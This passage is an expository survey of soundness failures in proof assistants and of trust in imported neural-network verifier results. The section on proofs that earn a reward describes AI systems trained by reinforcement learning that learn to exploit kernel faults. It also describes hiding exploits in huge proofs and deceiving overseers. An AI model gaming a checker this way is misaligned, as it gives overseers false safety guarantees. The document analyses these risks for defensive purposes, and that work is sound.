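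Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, the developers' list of serious faults, describes the problem with propositional extensionality as "not a bug per se but an incompatibility discovered late". The Sets library had assumed this axiom since version 6.1 and had been inconsistent since then. Kunčar and Popescu say the problem took 17 years to discover. In early 2014 Dénès found a dual form of the contradiction that uses infinite data. Abel (2014, *Propositional extensionality*) reproduced it in Agda with an older mechanism for such data. Dénès (2014, *Propositional extensionality*) took this as a sign of "more than just an implementation bug".

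The developers repaired the clash in October 2014 by making the termination check stricter. They kept the axiom, which is still in Rocq Prover's *PropExtensionality.v*. Dénès had said in January that blocking the contradiction was fairly easy, but that doing so without rejecting legitimate programs was harder. The cart proof was never at risk of rejection, because its recursion counts down the number of time steps and its algebra does not need the axiom. Lean also has propositional extensionality as a standard axiom, but its kernel has no comparable termination check because it accepts only built-in forms of recursion for each data type.

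Rocq's termination check, called the guard check, has caused further problems. The release page for version 9.1 (Rocq Prover, 2025) mentions a fix for "incorrect guard checking leading to inconsistencies". *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport*, an undated advisory from the security company VulnCheck, describes another proof of False in versions up to 9.2.0. The proof uses two axioms that follow from univalence, the principle that equivalent types are equal. According to the advisory, a fix exists but is not yet part of Rocq. The advisory is weaker evidence than an entry in the developers' own list.

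Another inconsistency in Coq involved its library of real numbers. In June 2002, the library began to combine two axioms. One makes it possible to decide whether two real numbers are equal. The other, called description, produces an object from a proof that exactly one object fits a given condition. At the time, Coq also allowed a type in the universe Set to quantify over all types in Set. Hugo Herbelin and Benjamin Werner found that these principles were inconsistent together, and in October 2004 the developers gave up this form of quantification. No copy of the contradiction seems to survive, since the developers' list includes a note that someone needs to find the example again.

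Anyone who proved the cart theorem for real positions in Coq 7.4 would have loaded this library. The proof would probably also have used an axiom for comparing real numbers, because the definition of |x| depends on whether x is negative. But the cart's algebra doesn't require quantifying over all of Set, so the proof would still work after the repair.

### Axioms that users add

A participant in *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* points out that a kernel accepts a user's own axioms like any others, as long as proofs apply them with the right types.

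An axiom that looks obviously true can still make a theory inconsistent. In *Classical Logic and Coq*, Geuvers added a strong form of excluded middle to Coq, which lets a function choose what to return by testing whether a proposition is true. Geuvers then derived a contradiction by adapting a short version of Girard's paradox. The derivation depended on quantification over all of Set. Since Coq dropped this in 2004, users have been able to add the axiom safely, assuming that set theory is consistent.

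Whether an axiom is safe depends on the rest of the theory. Agda once treated type constructors as injective, so if lists of A and lists of B were the same type, A and B had to be the same type too. Chung-Kil Hur showed that this contradicts excluded middle. Werner (2010), in *Agda with excluded middle is inconsistent*, pointed out that a theory can refute excluded middle and still be consistent. Such a theory becomes inconsistent only when a user adds excluded middle as an axiom. Similarly, a contributor to *What do you think of axioms?* warns that a proof may load two libraries whose axioms are incompatible.

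Axioms about floating-point numbers matter more for learned controllers. Coq 8.11 introduced axioms that link the processor's floating-point operations to a mathematical description of them. According to the developers' list, versions 8.11.0 to 8.11.2 described the comparison ≤ incorrectly, which let users prove False. An error in the code that classifies floating-point numbers also let users prove False, and it lasted until version 8.15.1. The cart theorem is about real numbers and does not use these axioms, but a proof about the deployed network, with its rounded arithmetic, might well have compared floating-point numbers with ≤ and so relied on a false axiom.

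The car proof in *Vehicle* also relies on postulates. Agda's `--safe` option rejects all postulates, since a user can postulate anything. A designer can avoid postulates by proving the theorem for every function N that satisfies the bound. The bound is then a condition in the theorem and not an axiom, so a false bound cannot make the theory inconsistent.

### What the record supports

Most of the mathematics survived these repairs because the contradictions needed unusual constructions, such as the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves, a function applied to itself, or a type and a constant defined in terms of each other. Ordinary proofs used the same principles without such constructions, so a repair could rule them out and leave the proofs almost unchanged. Users of a proof assistant can easily test this by rerunning their old proofs on the repaired version. The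 main losses were results that depended on the fault, such as Martin-Löf's termination proof.

This record includes only contradictions that somebody found, so it is less informative about any that remain undiscovered. The people who found them were mostly examining the foundations. Russell was studying a proof by Georg Cantor about infinite sets, and Kunčar and Popescu were trying to prove Isabelle's definitions consistent. None of these contradictions was discovered through a false theorem about numbers or programs. Coq's termination check and propositional extensionality coexisted for 17 years, which suggests that years of use by people who aren't examining the foundations are weak evidence of consistency.

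Coq's list rates that clash as "unlikely to be exploited by chance (?)", with the question mark in the original. That estimate is reasonable for people writing honest proofs, but not for an automatic search for anything the kernel will accept.

A repair produces a new theory, which needs its own evidence of consistency. Frege's appendix replaced one faulty law with another, and Isabelle's 2007 check stopped circular definitions among constants but missed those that passed through types. If the cart proof still works after a repair, it did not depend on the contradiction the repair removed, but the repaired theory may contain another.

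## Errors in the program that checks proofs

Even when a theory is consistent, the kernel (the program that checks its proofs) may accept a contradiction if its code contains an error. Most inference rules apply only under certain conditions. If a programmer forgets to test one of these conditions, the kernel in effect checks proofs in a different theory, which may be inconsistent.

A small error in the kernel, the program that checks proofs, can make it accept false theorems. For example, a standard rule of logic allows one to conclude that a statement holds for every number if it has been proved for x without assuming anything about x. A kernel that applies this rule without checking for assumptions could take a statement proved only under the assumption that x = 0 and conclude that it holds for every number.

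1. Assume that |x| ≤ 1. It follows trivially that |x| ≤ 1.
2. By the rule, every number y satisfies |y| ≤ 1. The theory forbids this step, because step 1 assumed something about x.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together prove "if |x| ≤ 1, then |y| ≤ 1 for every y", which no longer rests on the assumption.
4. Put 0 for x. Since |0| ≤ 1, every number lies between −1 and 1.

By this argument, the outward-pushing cart never leaves its track, and 2 ≤ 1. The x in step 1 is a free variable, which names an unspecified object and has meaning only inside the argument.

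A bug that lets the proof checker accept a false statement can do as much damage as a contradiction in the theory, but it is easier to fix. Programmers add the missing check without changing the theory, and proofs that followed the rules still pass.

### Two kernel designs

In Milner's LCF design, named after his system Logic for Computable Functions, only the inference rules can create theorems. Each rule is a function in a programming language. One rule, for example, takes the theorems "if A, then B" and A, returns the theorem B, and rejects any other input. Users can therefore write large and careless proof-search programs, because at worst these fail to produce a theorem. HOL Light and Isabelle work this way. The design does not protect against errors in the kernel's own rules. A generalisation function without the test above would produce false theorems whatever language it was written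 in.

Lean, Rocq and Agda follow a different design, in which a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the whole expression and compares it with the statement. In *What is the kernel?*, ammkrn lists the main parts of Lean's kernel: names, universe levels, expressions, declarations, a table of everything declared so far, and operations on expressions such as substitution. One type may contain 2 + 2 where the other has 4, so the kernel needs a program evaluator to check that they agree. It also contains rules for introducing new data types and for recursion over them.

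Paulson objects to how much these kernels contain, observing that only systems with stored proofs seem to need all this machinery in the trusted part. HOL Light's kernel has fewer than 700 lines and can evaluate almost nothing. When a user defines a recursive function, a program outside the kernel proves from simpler principles that a function with the desired equations exists. A mistake in that program leads to a failed definition, whereas a mistake in Lean's built-in treatment of data types can lead to a proof of False. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that prompted his article exploited a mistake of the second kind. Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs on his own side too, in Isabelle, and that a monstrous new one might turn up tomorrow.

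Defenders of stored proofs reply that safety depends on more than the kernel's length. In an LCF system, the code that builds proofs runs in the same process as the kernel, and only the programming language stops that code from tampering with theorems. If the language lets a program alter a theorem after the kernel has created it, a short kernel gives no protection. Mark Adams proved False in HOL Light this way in five lines, even though Harrison had proved the inference rules consistent. A checker that reads a stored proof as plain data also needs a working compiler to run its own code, but it doesn't rely on the language to restrain other code.

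De Moura used a similar argument when some users proposed restricting metaprograms, programs that run while Lean reads a file and help to build its proofs. He called the idea misguided because an attacker can write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory, so the kernel itself has to reject bad expressions. This is a good argument for storing proofs, but storing them helps only when someone checks them in a separate process. In everyday use, Lean's kernel shares a process with the metaprograms, much as an LCF kernel does.

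Stored proofs need not be a burden, because once Lean has checked a theorem, later proofs refer to it by name and the kernel does not recheck the old proof.

Counting errors cannot easily settle the dispute, because the number of bugs found depends on how many users a system has, how many of them read its source code, and whether the developers publish what they find. Metamath is about as simple as a proof system can be, since its checkers do little more than substitute strings of symbols, but one user reported finding soundness bugs in a couple of the major checkers because so few people had looked. Size still matters, because a kernel without an evaluator cannot have evaluator bugs, and Rocq's record shows that avoiding them is a substantial benefit.

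### Rocq's record

Coq's developers keep a list of critical bugs that goes back to version 8.0, released in 2004. The 2024 edition, for version 8.20, lists 49 fixed bugs, six unfixed ones, and one that they fixed but consider probably impossible to exploit. This is an average of between two and three bugs a year.

| Part of the system | Fixed bugs |
|---|---|
| Evaluating and comparing expressions | 19 |
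| Universe levels | 7 |
| Basic typing rules, including the termination check | 6 |
| Conflicts with axioms in the library | 6 |
| Modules | 5 |
| Access to the fields of records | 3 |
| Other | 3 |

The conflicts with axioms include the contradictions described in the previous section, where the theory itself was at fault. Most of the remaining bugs are ordinary programming errors. The largest group is in the evaluators, of which Rocq has several because the simplest is slow. One evaluator confused constructors, the basic forms that data of a given type can take, when a type had more than 256 of them. Another translated Rocq's names into names in OCaml, the language Rocq is written in, and could give True and False the same name.

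Evaluators matter more for learned controllers than for most mathematics. The cart's algebra hardly uses them, but a proof that runs a network layer by layer inside the proof assistant depends on them for every multiplication. Several entries in the list concern floating-point numbers and arrays, which make up a network.

A single change to the handling of universes on 23 May 2006 introduced at least two bugs. Hugo Herbelin fixed one in October 2011, and Maxime Dénès fixed the other in January 2014, more than seven years after the change.

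Two of the six unfixed bugs affect the command that prints a theorem's assumptions. In certain combinations with modules, it doesn't show that the user had switched off a safety check. Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, rejects the resulting files.

### An automated search

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of False. The search produced seven in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, and two in nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust.

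For the bug search, Stérin reused the set-up of an experiment from the month before, which had tested whether the model could prove true theorems. In that experiment, he and Yannick Forster gave the model no human input beyond the prompt (Stérin, 2026, *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*). It proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in a Rocq proof of BB(4), a result about how long simple four-state computing machines can run before they stop, and 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals. The bug search thus needed no special tool for attacking software, because a general model that could write valid proofs could also write proofs that the checker should have rejected.

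Seven faults is a large number compared with the 49 that Rocq's developers had fixed in twenty years. The search's failure to find any in Lean is harder to interpret. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, four Lean releases fixed eight faults that the developers describe as soundness problems or as a route to a proof of False, all found by people working with other AI models. Some of these faults were probably already present in March, and if so, the search missed them. The Lean result shows only that one model with one set-up found no faults. The figures also do not help to choose between the two kernel designs, because all three programs read stored proofs.

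### Two missing checks in Lean

The first of the eight faults, issue 14484, concerned free variables. Besides definitions and theorems, Lean has opaque declarations, which introduce a constant and hide its value, so later proofs can use only its type. The kernel must still check the hidden value, because it is the only evidence that anything of that type exists. If users could declare a constant of type False without giving a value, they would have a contradiction.

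The value must also contain no free variables. A free variable stands for something that the author has assumed but not supplied, like the x in the faulty argument about the cart. The kernel rejected values with free variables in definitions and theorems but did not check for them in opaque declarations, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) explains. The repair extended the check to opaque declarations.

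Patrick Hulin found the fault with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had more direct ways of getting bad proofs accepted. The fault did not affect Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for proofs that may be dishonest. Comparator exports the finished proof to a file and checks it in a separate process.

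The second fault, which the developers fixed under the number 14806, is subtler because every individual result the kernel returned was mathematically correct. The fault lay in the test that decides whether two expressions are equal by calculation. The test is sound, so the expressions are equal whenever it returns "yes". It is also incomplete, so it sometimes fails to detect that expressions are equal and returns "no". This is normally harmless because, at worst, the kernel rejects a valid proof.

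To save time, the kernel stored the "yes" results of its equality test by putting equal expressions into groups. Suppose v0, v1 and v2 are expressions for the same number, and the test finds that v0 equals v1 and that v1 equals v2, but fails to find that v0 equals v2 when it compares them directly. The kernel returned "no" for v0 and v2 if it compared them first, but "yes" if it had already compared the other two pairs, because those comparisons had put all three expressions into one group.

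Other parts of the kernel relied on the same query always returning the same result. For every new data type, the kernel generates a function called a recursor, which performs recursion and induction over that type. The recursor's own type specifies what it needs and what it returns, and must match its computation rule, which specifies how it calculates. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that a specially built input exploited the changing results to produce a recursor whose type and rule disagreed, and then used it to prove False. The kernel now stores the result for each pair separately and no longer combines them.

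Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found this fault with help from the company's internal models and reported it. An OpenAI agent then built two different exploits from it. A reviewer who checked the equality test line by line might well have approved it, since it never returned "equal" for unequal things. The error was in how the test and the cache worked together, so proving the test correct on its own would not have revealed it.

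The same release repaired a fault in how the kernel recognises propositions (14807), and tightened the rules for new data types.

### Faults beneath the kernel

A kernel with correct code can still accept a false proof if the software it runs on has a bug. Lean's runtime, which manages memory for every Lean program, counts the references to each object and reuses the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The count had 32 bits, enough for a few billion references. Beyond that it overflowed and started again from the other end of its range. The runtime could then discard an object that the kernel was still using, and the kernel would read whatever had replaced it.

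A fault in how Lean's runtime counted references to objects could let an attacker prove False on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Version 4.33.1 fixed this (14838) by keeping a count at its maximum once it gets there, so the runtime never discards the object. Studying the kernel's typing rules would not have revealed the fault, because it was in the runtime. Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

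Lean version 4.33.1 also addressed bugs in GMP, a widely used library that handles Lean's arithmetic on very large whole numbers. GMP versions before 6.3.0 can make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases (14833), and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2. The developers now require 6.3.0 or later. They also limited the numbers that the kernel will compute to 128 megabytes each, which allows more than 300 million decimal digits. Ordinary proofs about networks need far smaller numbers. For example, if every weight is a multiple of 2⁻²⁴, exact arithmetic through 50 layers produces fractions whose denominators have about 1,200 binary digits.

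*Who watches the watchers* describes an experiment on lean-zip, a compression library written and verified in Lean. The experiment removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to unverified C code. Claude then directed a fuzzing campaign, which ran the program on huge numbers of altered inputs to find failures. In over 105 million runs, the verified code had no memory faults, but the campaign found one in Lean's runtime, in a function that allocates arrays. This fault affected every version of Lean up to then. The experiment did not show that the fault could lead to a proof of False, but it does show that errors tend to occur in unverified code, and Lean's kernel depends on the runtime as much as lean-zip does. Similarly, two unfixed bugs in Rocq can corrupt the memory of its faster evaluators, and both go back to version 8.1.

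### Ordinary source code and constructed input

Some kernel faults can affect any user, while others matter only to those who accept proofs from untrusted sources. Rocq's list of kernel faults gives a risk level for many entries, ranging from "could be exploited by mistake" to "none (requires crafted .vo file)". A .vo file is a compiled Rocq file.

The first kind includes a fault in how Coq stored modules. From about version 8.2, compiled files left out some of the conditions on universe levels that their proofs relied on. Two files could therefore each be correct but have contradictory conditions, and Coq would combine them without reporting an error. Enrico Tassi found this in 2014 when he ran coqchk on the Mathematical Components library, a large body of mathematics that nobody had written to exploit a fault in Coq.

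Ordinary Lean source code is unlikely to trigger most of the recent faults. A program called the elaborator translates a user's source text into the expressions that the kernel reads. It makes many checks of its own, so bad expressions rarely reach the kernel by accident. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the faults in the equality cache, the reference count and the recognition of propositions all "need a deliberately constructed input rather than ordinary source code". They matter to someone who checks proofs from an untrusted source, but not to a team that only processes its own code.

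Constructed inputs also differ in whether they still work after export to a separate checker. The notes for version 4.33.0 classify the soundness bugs fixed in that version on this basis. Most, including the free-variable fault, work only from inside the Lean process. Two also affect users of Comparator unless they run another checker alongside it. One of those two is the fault behind the false Collatz disproof, which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes as exploitable "even when using comparator".

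If an engineer wrote the cart proof by hand in ordinary Lean, the eight faults give almost no reason to doubt it. The proof defines no unusual data types, declares nothing opaque and does not create billions of references. The engineer could not have triggered one of the faults by accident without first bypassing the elaborator, which takes some effort.

### When any accepted proof earns a reward

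This reassurance depends on who writes the proof. Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its many attempts and making attempts like the successful ones more likely. Proof assistants are convenient for this because the kernel can score the attempts without a human judge. But the score measures only whether the kernel accepted an attempt, so a faulty kernel can reward one that isn't a valid proof.

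Making more attempts is enough by itself to raise the chance of triggering a fault in the checker. Suppose one attempt in ten million triggers a fault by accident. Someone who writes 10,000 proofs in a career has about one chance in a thousand of triggering it, while a training run with 100 million attempts would trigger it ten times on average. These figures are invented, but the ratio between a person's output and a training run's is realistic enough.

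A flaw in the proof checker matters more after the system first exploits it, because training then reinforces the exploit. Suppose honest methods solve 30% of the training problems. A working exploit gets proofs accepted for all of them, including those whose statements are false, so training on the score favours the exploit over any amount of mathematical skill. This can happen without the system intending to deceive, since it only has to repeat what worked.

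The elaborator is also a weaker barrier against AI systems than against people. A Lean file may contain metaprograms, which can pass expressions directly to the kernel. Few people write metaprograms for everyday proofs, but an AI system that produces whole files can include one as easily as any other text, so its ordinary output may contain a "deliberately constructed input".

Views on how urgent this problem is have changed quickly. In May 2025, Rute was already asking for a checker that people could use safely in adversarial situations, such as AI-generated proofs and cash prizes for proofs. That December, Rute wrote that AI systems had rarely exploited quirks of Lean so far but could come to do so more often. The faults of July and August 2026 followed within eight months.

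*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) describes a $256 bet between two practitioners, Max and Thomas. Max bets that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, that at least two experienced Lean programmers will discuss it, and that the flaw will take at least 48 hours to discover. The flaw may be an exploit or a subtly wrong statement. He argues that laboratories have strong commercial reasons to train on proof assistants and that systems trained this way regularly learn to cheat. He thinks such cheating may already have happened, because it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported by looking for them or found some because a system cheated during training.

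Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms professionally, agrees that more bugs exist and that AI systems will exploit them, but he doubts that an exploit would fool experts for long. Anything that passes Comparator has to go through an exported file that contains only declarations and expressions and cannot run code, so experts can load the file safely and examine it in many ways. Exploits also tend to be brittle. For example, the elaborator immediately rejects the malformed data type from the Collatz disproof if it is written as ordinary source code. He worries more about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof, since AI systems can produce millions of lines.

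Thomas's argument is convincing for proofs that attract attention. People are suspicious of a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and Gopinathan exposed that one within three days. But a false claim that a cart stays on its track wouldn't arouse suspicion, because it looks just like thousands of similar claims that are true. No expert will spend two days on it, and the automatic gate described earlier leaves no time for anyone to look.

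Automated search also helps defenders. Each of the eight faults was fixed because someone found it with an AI model and reported it, and anyone can run such a search before relying on a kernel. But defenders have to find every fault that a future search could reach, while an untrusted system that submits proofs needs to find only one they missed. A kernel that checks engineers' proofs may need to be sound only on the kind of input that people write. If it automatically accepts or rejects proofs from an untrusted system, it has to be sound on every input that fits in its memory.

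## Results taken from network verifiers and compiled code

Even a faultless kernel checks only the derivations it receives, and in a proof about a learned controller, the longest calculation usually happens outside the kernel. The cart's proof imports the bound on its network from a network verifier. Other proofs import results from compiled code, which runs much faster than the kernel's own evaluator. An error in either kind of program can make a false safety guarantee provable, just as a contradictory axiom can.

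### Why the calculation happens outside the kernel

The two-neuron network N(x) = 0.4 · ReLU(−x) − 0.6 · ReLU(x) was easy to bound by hand. A verifier has to bound networks too complex for that, so it computes with whole ranges of inputs. For x between 0 and 1, N(x) lies between −0.6 and 0, and 0.5x lies between 0 and 0.5. Adding the ranges puts N(x) + 0.5x between −0.6 and 0.5, which is too wide to prove the bound of 0.2. The true value is −0.1x, but adding ranges ignores that both terms depend on the same x.

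Splitting the range into pieces helps. For x between 0.9 and 1, the same method bounds the sum between −0.15 and −0.04, and twenty pieces of length 0.1 are enough for the whole track. A network with five inputs, like ACAS Xu, would need 20⁵ (3.2 million) pieces if each input were split into twenty.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, avoids much of this work. It bounds the neurons by linear functions of the inputs, which preserve the dependence on a shared x, and it splits a problem only where the bounds are still too loose. It runs on graphics processors, but the competition rules still allow up to six hours for a single set of related problems.

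Proof assistants are badly suited to calculations of this size. In their 2022 account of the car, Daggitt and colleagues noted that most proof assistants use excessive memory even to represent very small networks. Users also expect quick answers. Agda's users often recheck a file several times a minute, so running a 20-second verifier on every check would make the editor unusable.

### From a specification to an Agda postulate

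Vehicle, the tool behind the car proof, keeps the network and the heavy calculation outside Agda. It works in five steps.

1. The engineer writes the requirement in metres and supplies the trained network as a file in ONNX, a standard format for networks. Vehicle checks that the declared inputs and outputs match the file.
2. Vehicle negates the requirement, because verifiers search for counterexamples. The car's network fails if c(x, y) + 2x − y is at least 1.25 or at most −1.25, so one requirement becomes two queries.
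3. Vehicle rewrites the queries in the network's own rescaled inputs. If these are x₀ and x₁, then x = 8x₀ − 4 and y = 8x₁ − 4. One query therefore asks whether c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ can reach 5.25, and the other whether it can fall to 2.75.
4. Marabou searches for a solution to each query. Vehicle stores the answers on disk together with a hash of the network file, and translates any counterexample back into metres.
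5. Vehicle writes an Agda file that contains the network as a postulate and the requirement as a theorem. In place of a proof, the theorem has a macro, a small program that Agda runs while it checks the file. The macro asks Vehicle whether the stored answers are positive and still belong to the same network.

Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that steps 2 and 3 preserve the meaning of the requirement. They have not proved this for the Agda file in step 5, and they describe a weakness there in their 2022 account. If a user edits the generated theorem, say by changing 1.25 to 0.125, Vehicle will not detect the change, because an Agda macro cannot determine which file it is running in. Agda would then use a much stronger claim than the one Marabou confirmed.

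Vehicle is also limited to what Marabou can handle. It rejects any requirement that multiplies two variables, which rules out much of physics, such as a braking distance that grows with the square of the speed.

### From a control envelope to a network query

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method for networks that control systems with more realistic physics. The method starts from a proof in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant whose logic combines programs with differential equations. KeYmaera X's theorems cover motion between control decisions, which the cart theorem leaves out.

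*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) explains the method with a car at a position p > 0 that must never reach 0. The controller chooses a velocity v and can choose again within T seconds.

1. The engineer describes every choice that the controller may make. This description is called a control envelope. Here it allows any v with p + Tv > 0.
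2. KeYmaera X checks a proof that the car stays at positive positions forever if every choice lies within the envelope. The proof uses induction, as the cart's does.
3. A procedure called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula about the state before and after a decision. For the car, the formula requires that the controller leave the position alone, reset the clock, and set a velocity v with p + Tv > 0.
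4. A network verifier searches for a state with p > 0 in which the network's output breaks the formula.
5. If there is no such state, a theorem by Teuber and colleagues transfers the guarantee from the envelope to the network.

For the cart, the natural envelope allows every move u with |x + u| ≤ 0.8, since the disturbance adds at most 0.2. This is a weaker requirement on the network than |N(x) + 0.5x| ≤ 0.2. A network with N(0.3) = 0.2 breaks the old bound, because 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 > 0.2, but satisfies the envelope at that point, because 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 ≤ 0.8.

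The theorem in step 5 explicitly assumes that the verifier is sound. The search runs outside KeYmaera X in a tool called N³V, which relies on the network verifier nnenum and the solvers PicoSAT and Z3. N³V replaces curved constraints with linear approximations that nnenum can handle, then uses exact reasoning to discard counterexamples that exist only because of the approximation. Grouping the cases greatly reduces the number of queries. For the aircraft networks below, a naive expansion could produce up to 39 trillion queries, while N³V produced about 19,000.

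Those networks have 270 ReLU neurons each and issue vertical advisories to avoid collisions. Teuber and colleagues examined eight of them, one for each previous advisory, against an intruder in level flight. Two were safe, leaving aside "clear of conflict" advisories. The other six were unsafe, and N³V found between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions for each. In one counterexample, the network issues an advisory to climb and then one to descend steeply, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

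The two positive verdicts are almost the only results that require trust in N³V. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network and simulating the flight, but N³V provides no comparable evidence to check for a "safe" verdict.

Prebet and colleagues later applied the method to a car on a highway, with varying reaction times and braking power. They found many counterexamples in two trained networks, partly because the simulator used for training behaved slightly differently from the written specification used in the proof.

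The ModelPlex formula can also make the imported result unnecessary. The engineer can have a small program, called a monitor, test each of the network's outputs against the formula at run time and replace an unsafe one with a fallback, instead of proving in advance that the network obeys the formula. On the cart, the monitor would apply −0.5x whenever |x + N(x)| exceeds 0.8. The guarantee then depends on the monitor and the fallback rather than on the network. Prebet and colleagues mention VeriPhy, a tool that generates such monitors with proved machine arithmetic. They still see a need for verification in advance, since some applications have no obvious fallback.

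### When the imported bound is false

As the first cart example showed, a false bound contradicts an explicit definition of the network. Suppose the definition gives N(0.3) = 0.2, but the verifier wrongly confirms the bound |N(x) + 0.5x| ≤ 0.2 and the engineer adds it as an axiom. At x = 0.3, the theory then proves 0.35 ≤ 0.2. It also proves the negation by arithmetic, so every statement follows.

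The cart is in no danger at this point. It moves from 0.3 to 0.5, and the disturbance then leaves it between 0.3 and 0.7. The verifier's error has no physical consequences here, but the resulting theory can still be used to prove that the outward-pushing cart is safe, along with any other statement formalised using the same axiom.

Vehicle avoids this contradiction because its network is a postulate, which Agda cannot evaluate. Daggitt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that letting Agda evaluate the network would take only a bit of effort. With that change, false imports could make the theory inconsistent, but users could also test the imported bound in Agda on a few thousand inputs and might catch the error.

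Postulating N also keeps the theory consistent only if the imported bounds agree with each other. Suppose another verifier, or a second run of the same one, reports that N(x) ≥ 0.1 for all x between 0.2 and 0.4. The original bound implies N(0.3) ≤ 0.05. No function satisfies both, so importing both leads to a contradiction even though nobody can evaluate N. This is another reason to state imported bounds as hypotheses of a theorem rather than as axioms.

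### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier that wrongly reports that a property holds can put a false bound into a proof. Nothing in its answer reveals the error, and such errors are hard to measure because nobody knows the right answer to difficult problems. A false counterexample doesn't put a false bound into a proof, and running the network on that input exposes the mistake.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) avoids this difficulty by using problems whose answers are known. Its networks are trained to have counterexamples that ordinary search methods fail to find, so a verifier that reports "holds" on such a problem is wrong. The benchmark revealed bugs in three of the most heavily used verifiers in the field: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. Of these, Vehicle calls Marabou. The benchmark can prove that a verifier has a fault, but its networks are fairly small, so it cannot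 show how often large problems trigger one.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) records that the α,β-CROWN team contributed a version of the benchmark to the annual competition. On most other problems, the competition relies on disagreement between tools to find wrong answers. If one tool reports that a property holds and another produces a valid counterexample, the organisers mark "holds" as wrong. A wrong "holds" is scored as correct if every tool misses the counterexample.

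The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and gives zero for "unknown". A tool therefore gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 16, and it can take a larger risk if the error is unlikely to be found. This rule is sensible for comparing research software but would be far too lax for accepting an axiom.

Another problem, described by Ladner and colleagues, is that competitions before 2026 accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints only within a small tolerance. Loosening the constraints changes the problem being checked, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. The organisers tried to fix this in 2026 by requiring the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. The output may still miss its constraints by up to 10⁻⁴ and earn full points, but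 such a counterexample no longer counts against tools that answered "holds".

Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. Suppose a tool reports that the cart's network exceeds the bound of 0.2, and the organisers' run of the network gives 0.19995. This result falls within the tolerance, so it does not discredit a proof that the bound holds. That is a fair way to treat rounding in a competition, but importing both answers into a proof assistant would make the theory inconsistent.

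Some developers now look for such errors while the verifier runs. ACT, a competitor in 2026, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the bounds it has computed. A result outside the bounds proves that the verifier is faulty, but passing the check proves very little because, like any test, it covers only some of the possible inputs.

### Rounding as a source of false bounds

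Many errors come from treating rounded numbers as exact. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed how to find such errors deliberately in MIPVerify, a verifier that determines whether any small change to an image can alter a network's classification of it.

Jia and Rinard took an image that MIPVerify had approved and reduced its brightness until MIPVerify would only just approve it. The brightness factor was typically within 10⁻⁷ of one that MIPVerify rejected. They then found a slightly changed image that came as close as possible to a different classification, and added random changes of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to it until rounding changed the network's classification. The final image lay within the permitted range, although MIPVerify had reported that no image in that range would be classified differently. They had to search separately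 for each implementation of the network, because programs for ordinary and graphics processors round differently. They could also make CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, give wrong results by designing the network's weights themselves.

Several verifiers compute carefully enough to bound a network's outputs correctly in real arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that these bounds don't necessarily hold for the deployed network, which computes in floating point. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, evaluated from left to right, gives 0 in single precision because the format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. The result is 1 in double precision, or in single precision if the subtraction comes first.

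Szász and colleagues built networks that use such calculations to detect where they are running and change their classifications in a chosen environment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Higher numerical precision in the verifiers would not have helped, because the real-valued network they examined was safe. Szász and colleagues conclude that a statement about a deployed network has to include the precision and possible orders of its operations.

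*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) has the best figures on how much this matters for a network that nobody has tampered with. Murray tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that has a formal proof of correctness and uses exact arithmetic, so any error had to come from the network's own rounding. The certifier computes L, an upper bound on how fast the winning class can lose its lead as the image changes. It certifies an image against all changes up to size ε if the lead is greater than L · ε. L usually overestimates this rate, so one might expect the excess to absorb any rounding error.

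Murray collected 30 counterexamples for each of three image classifiers, but only for values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. He found none among the ordinary test images at the values of ε that people use.

Murray then altered the classifier for handwritten digits by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer to cancel the effect. In real arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual ε of 0.3. For 24 of those images, he found another image within that distance that the rounded network classified differently. After similar changes to the other two classifiers, he refuted 204 and 370 certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9%. These are minimum counts, because the search can miss counterexamples.

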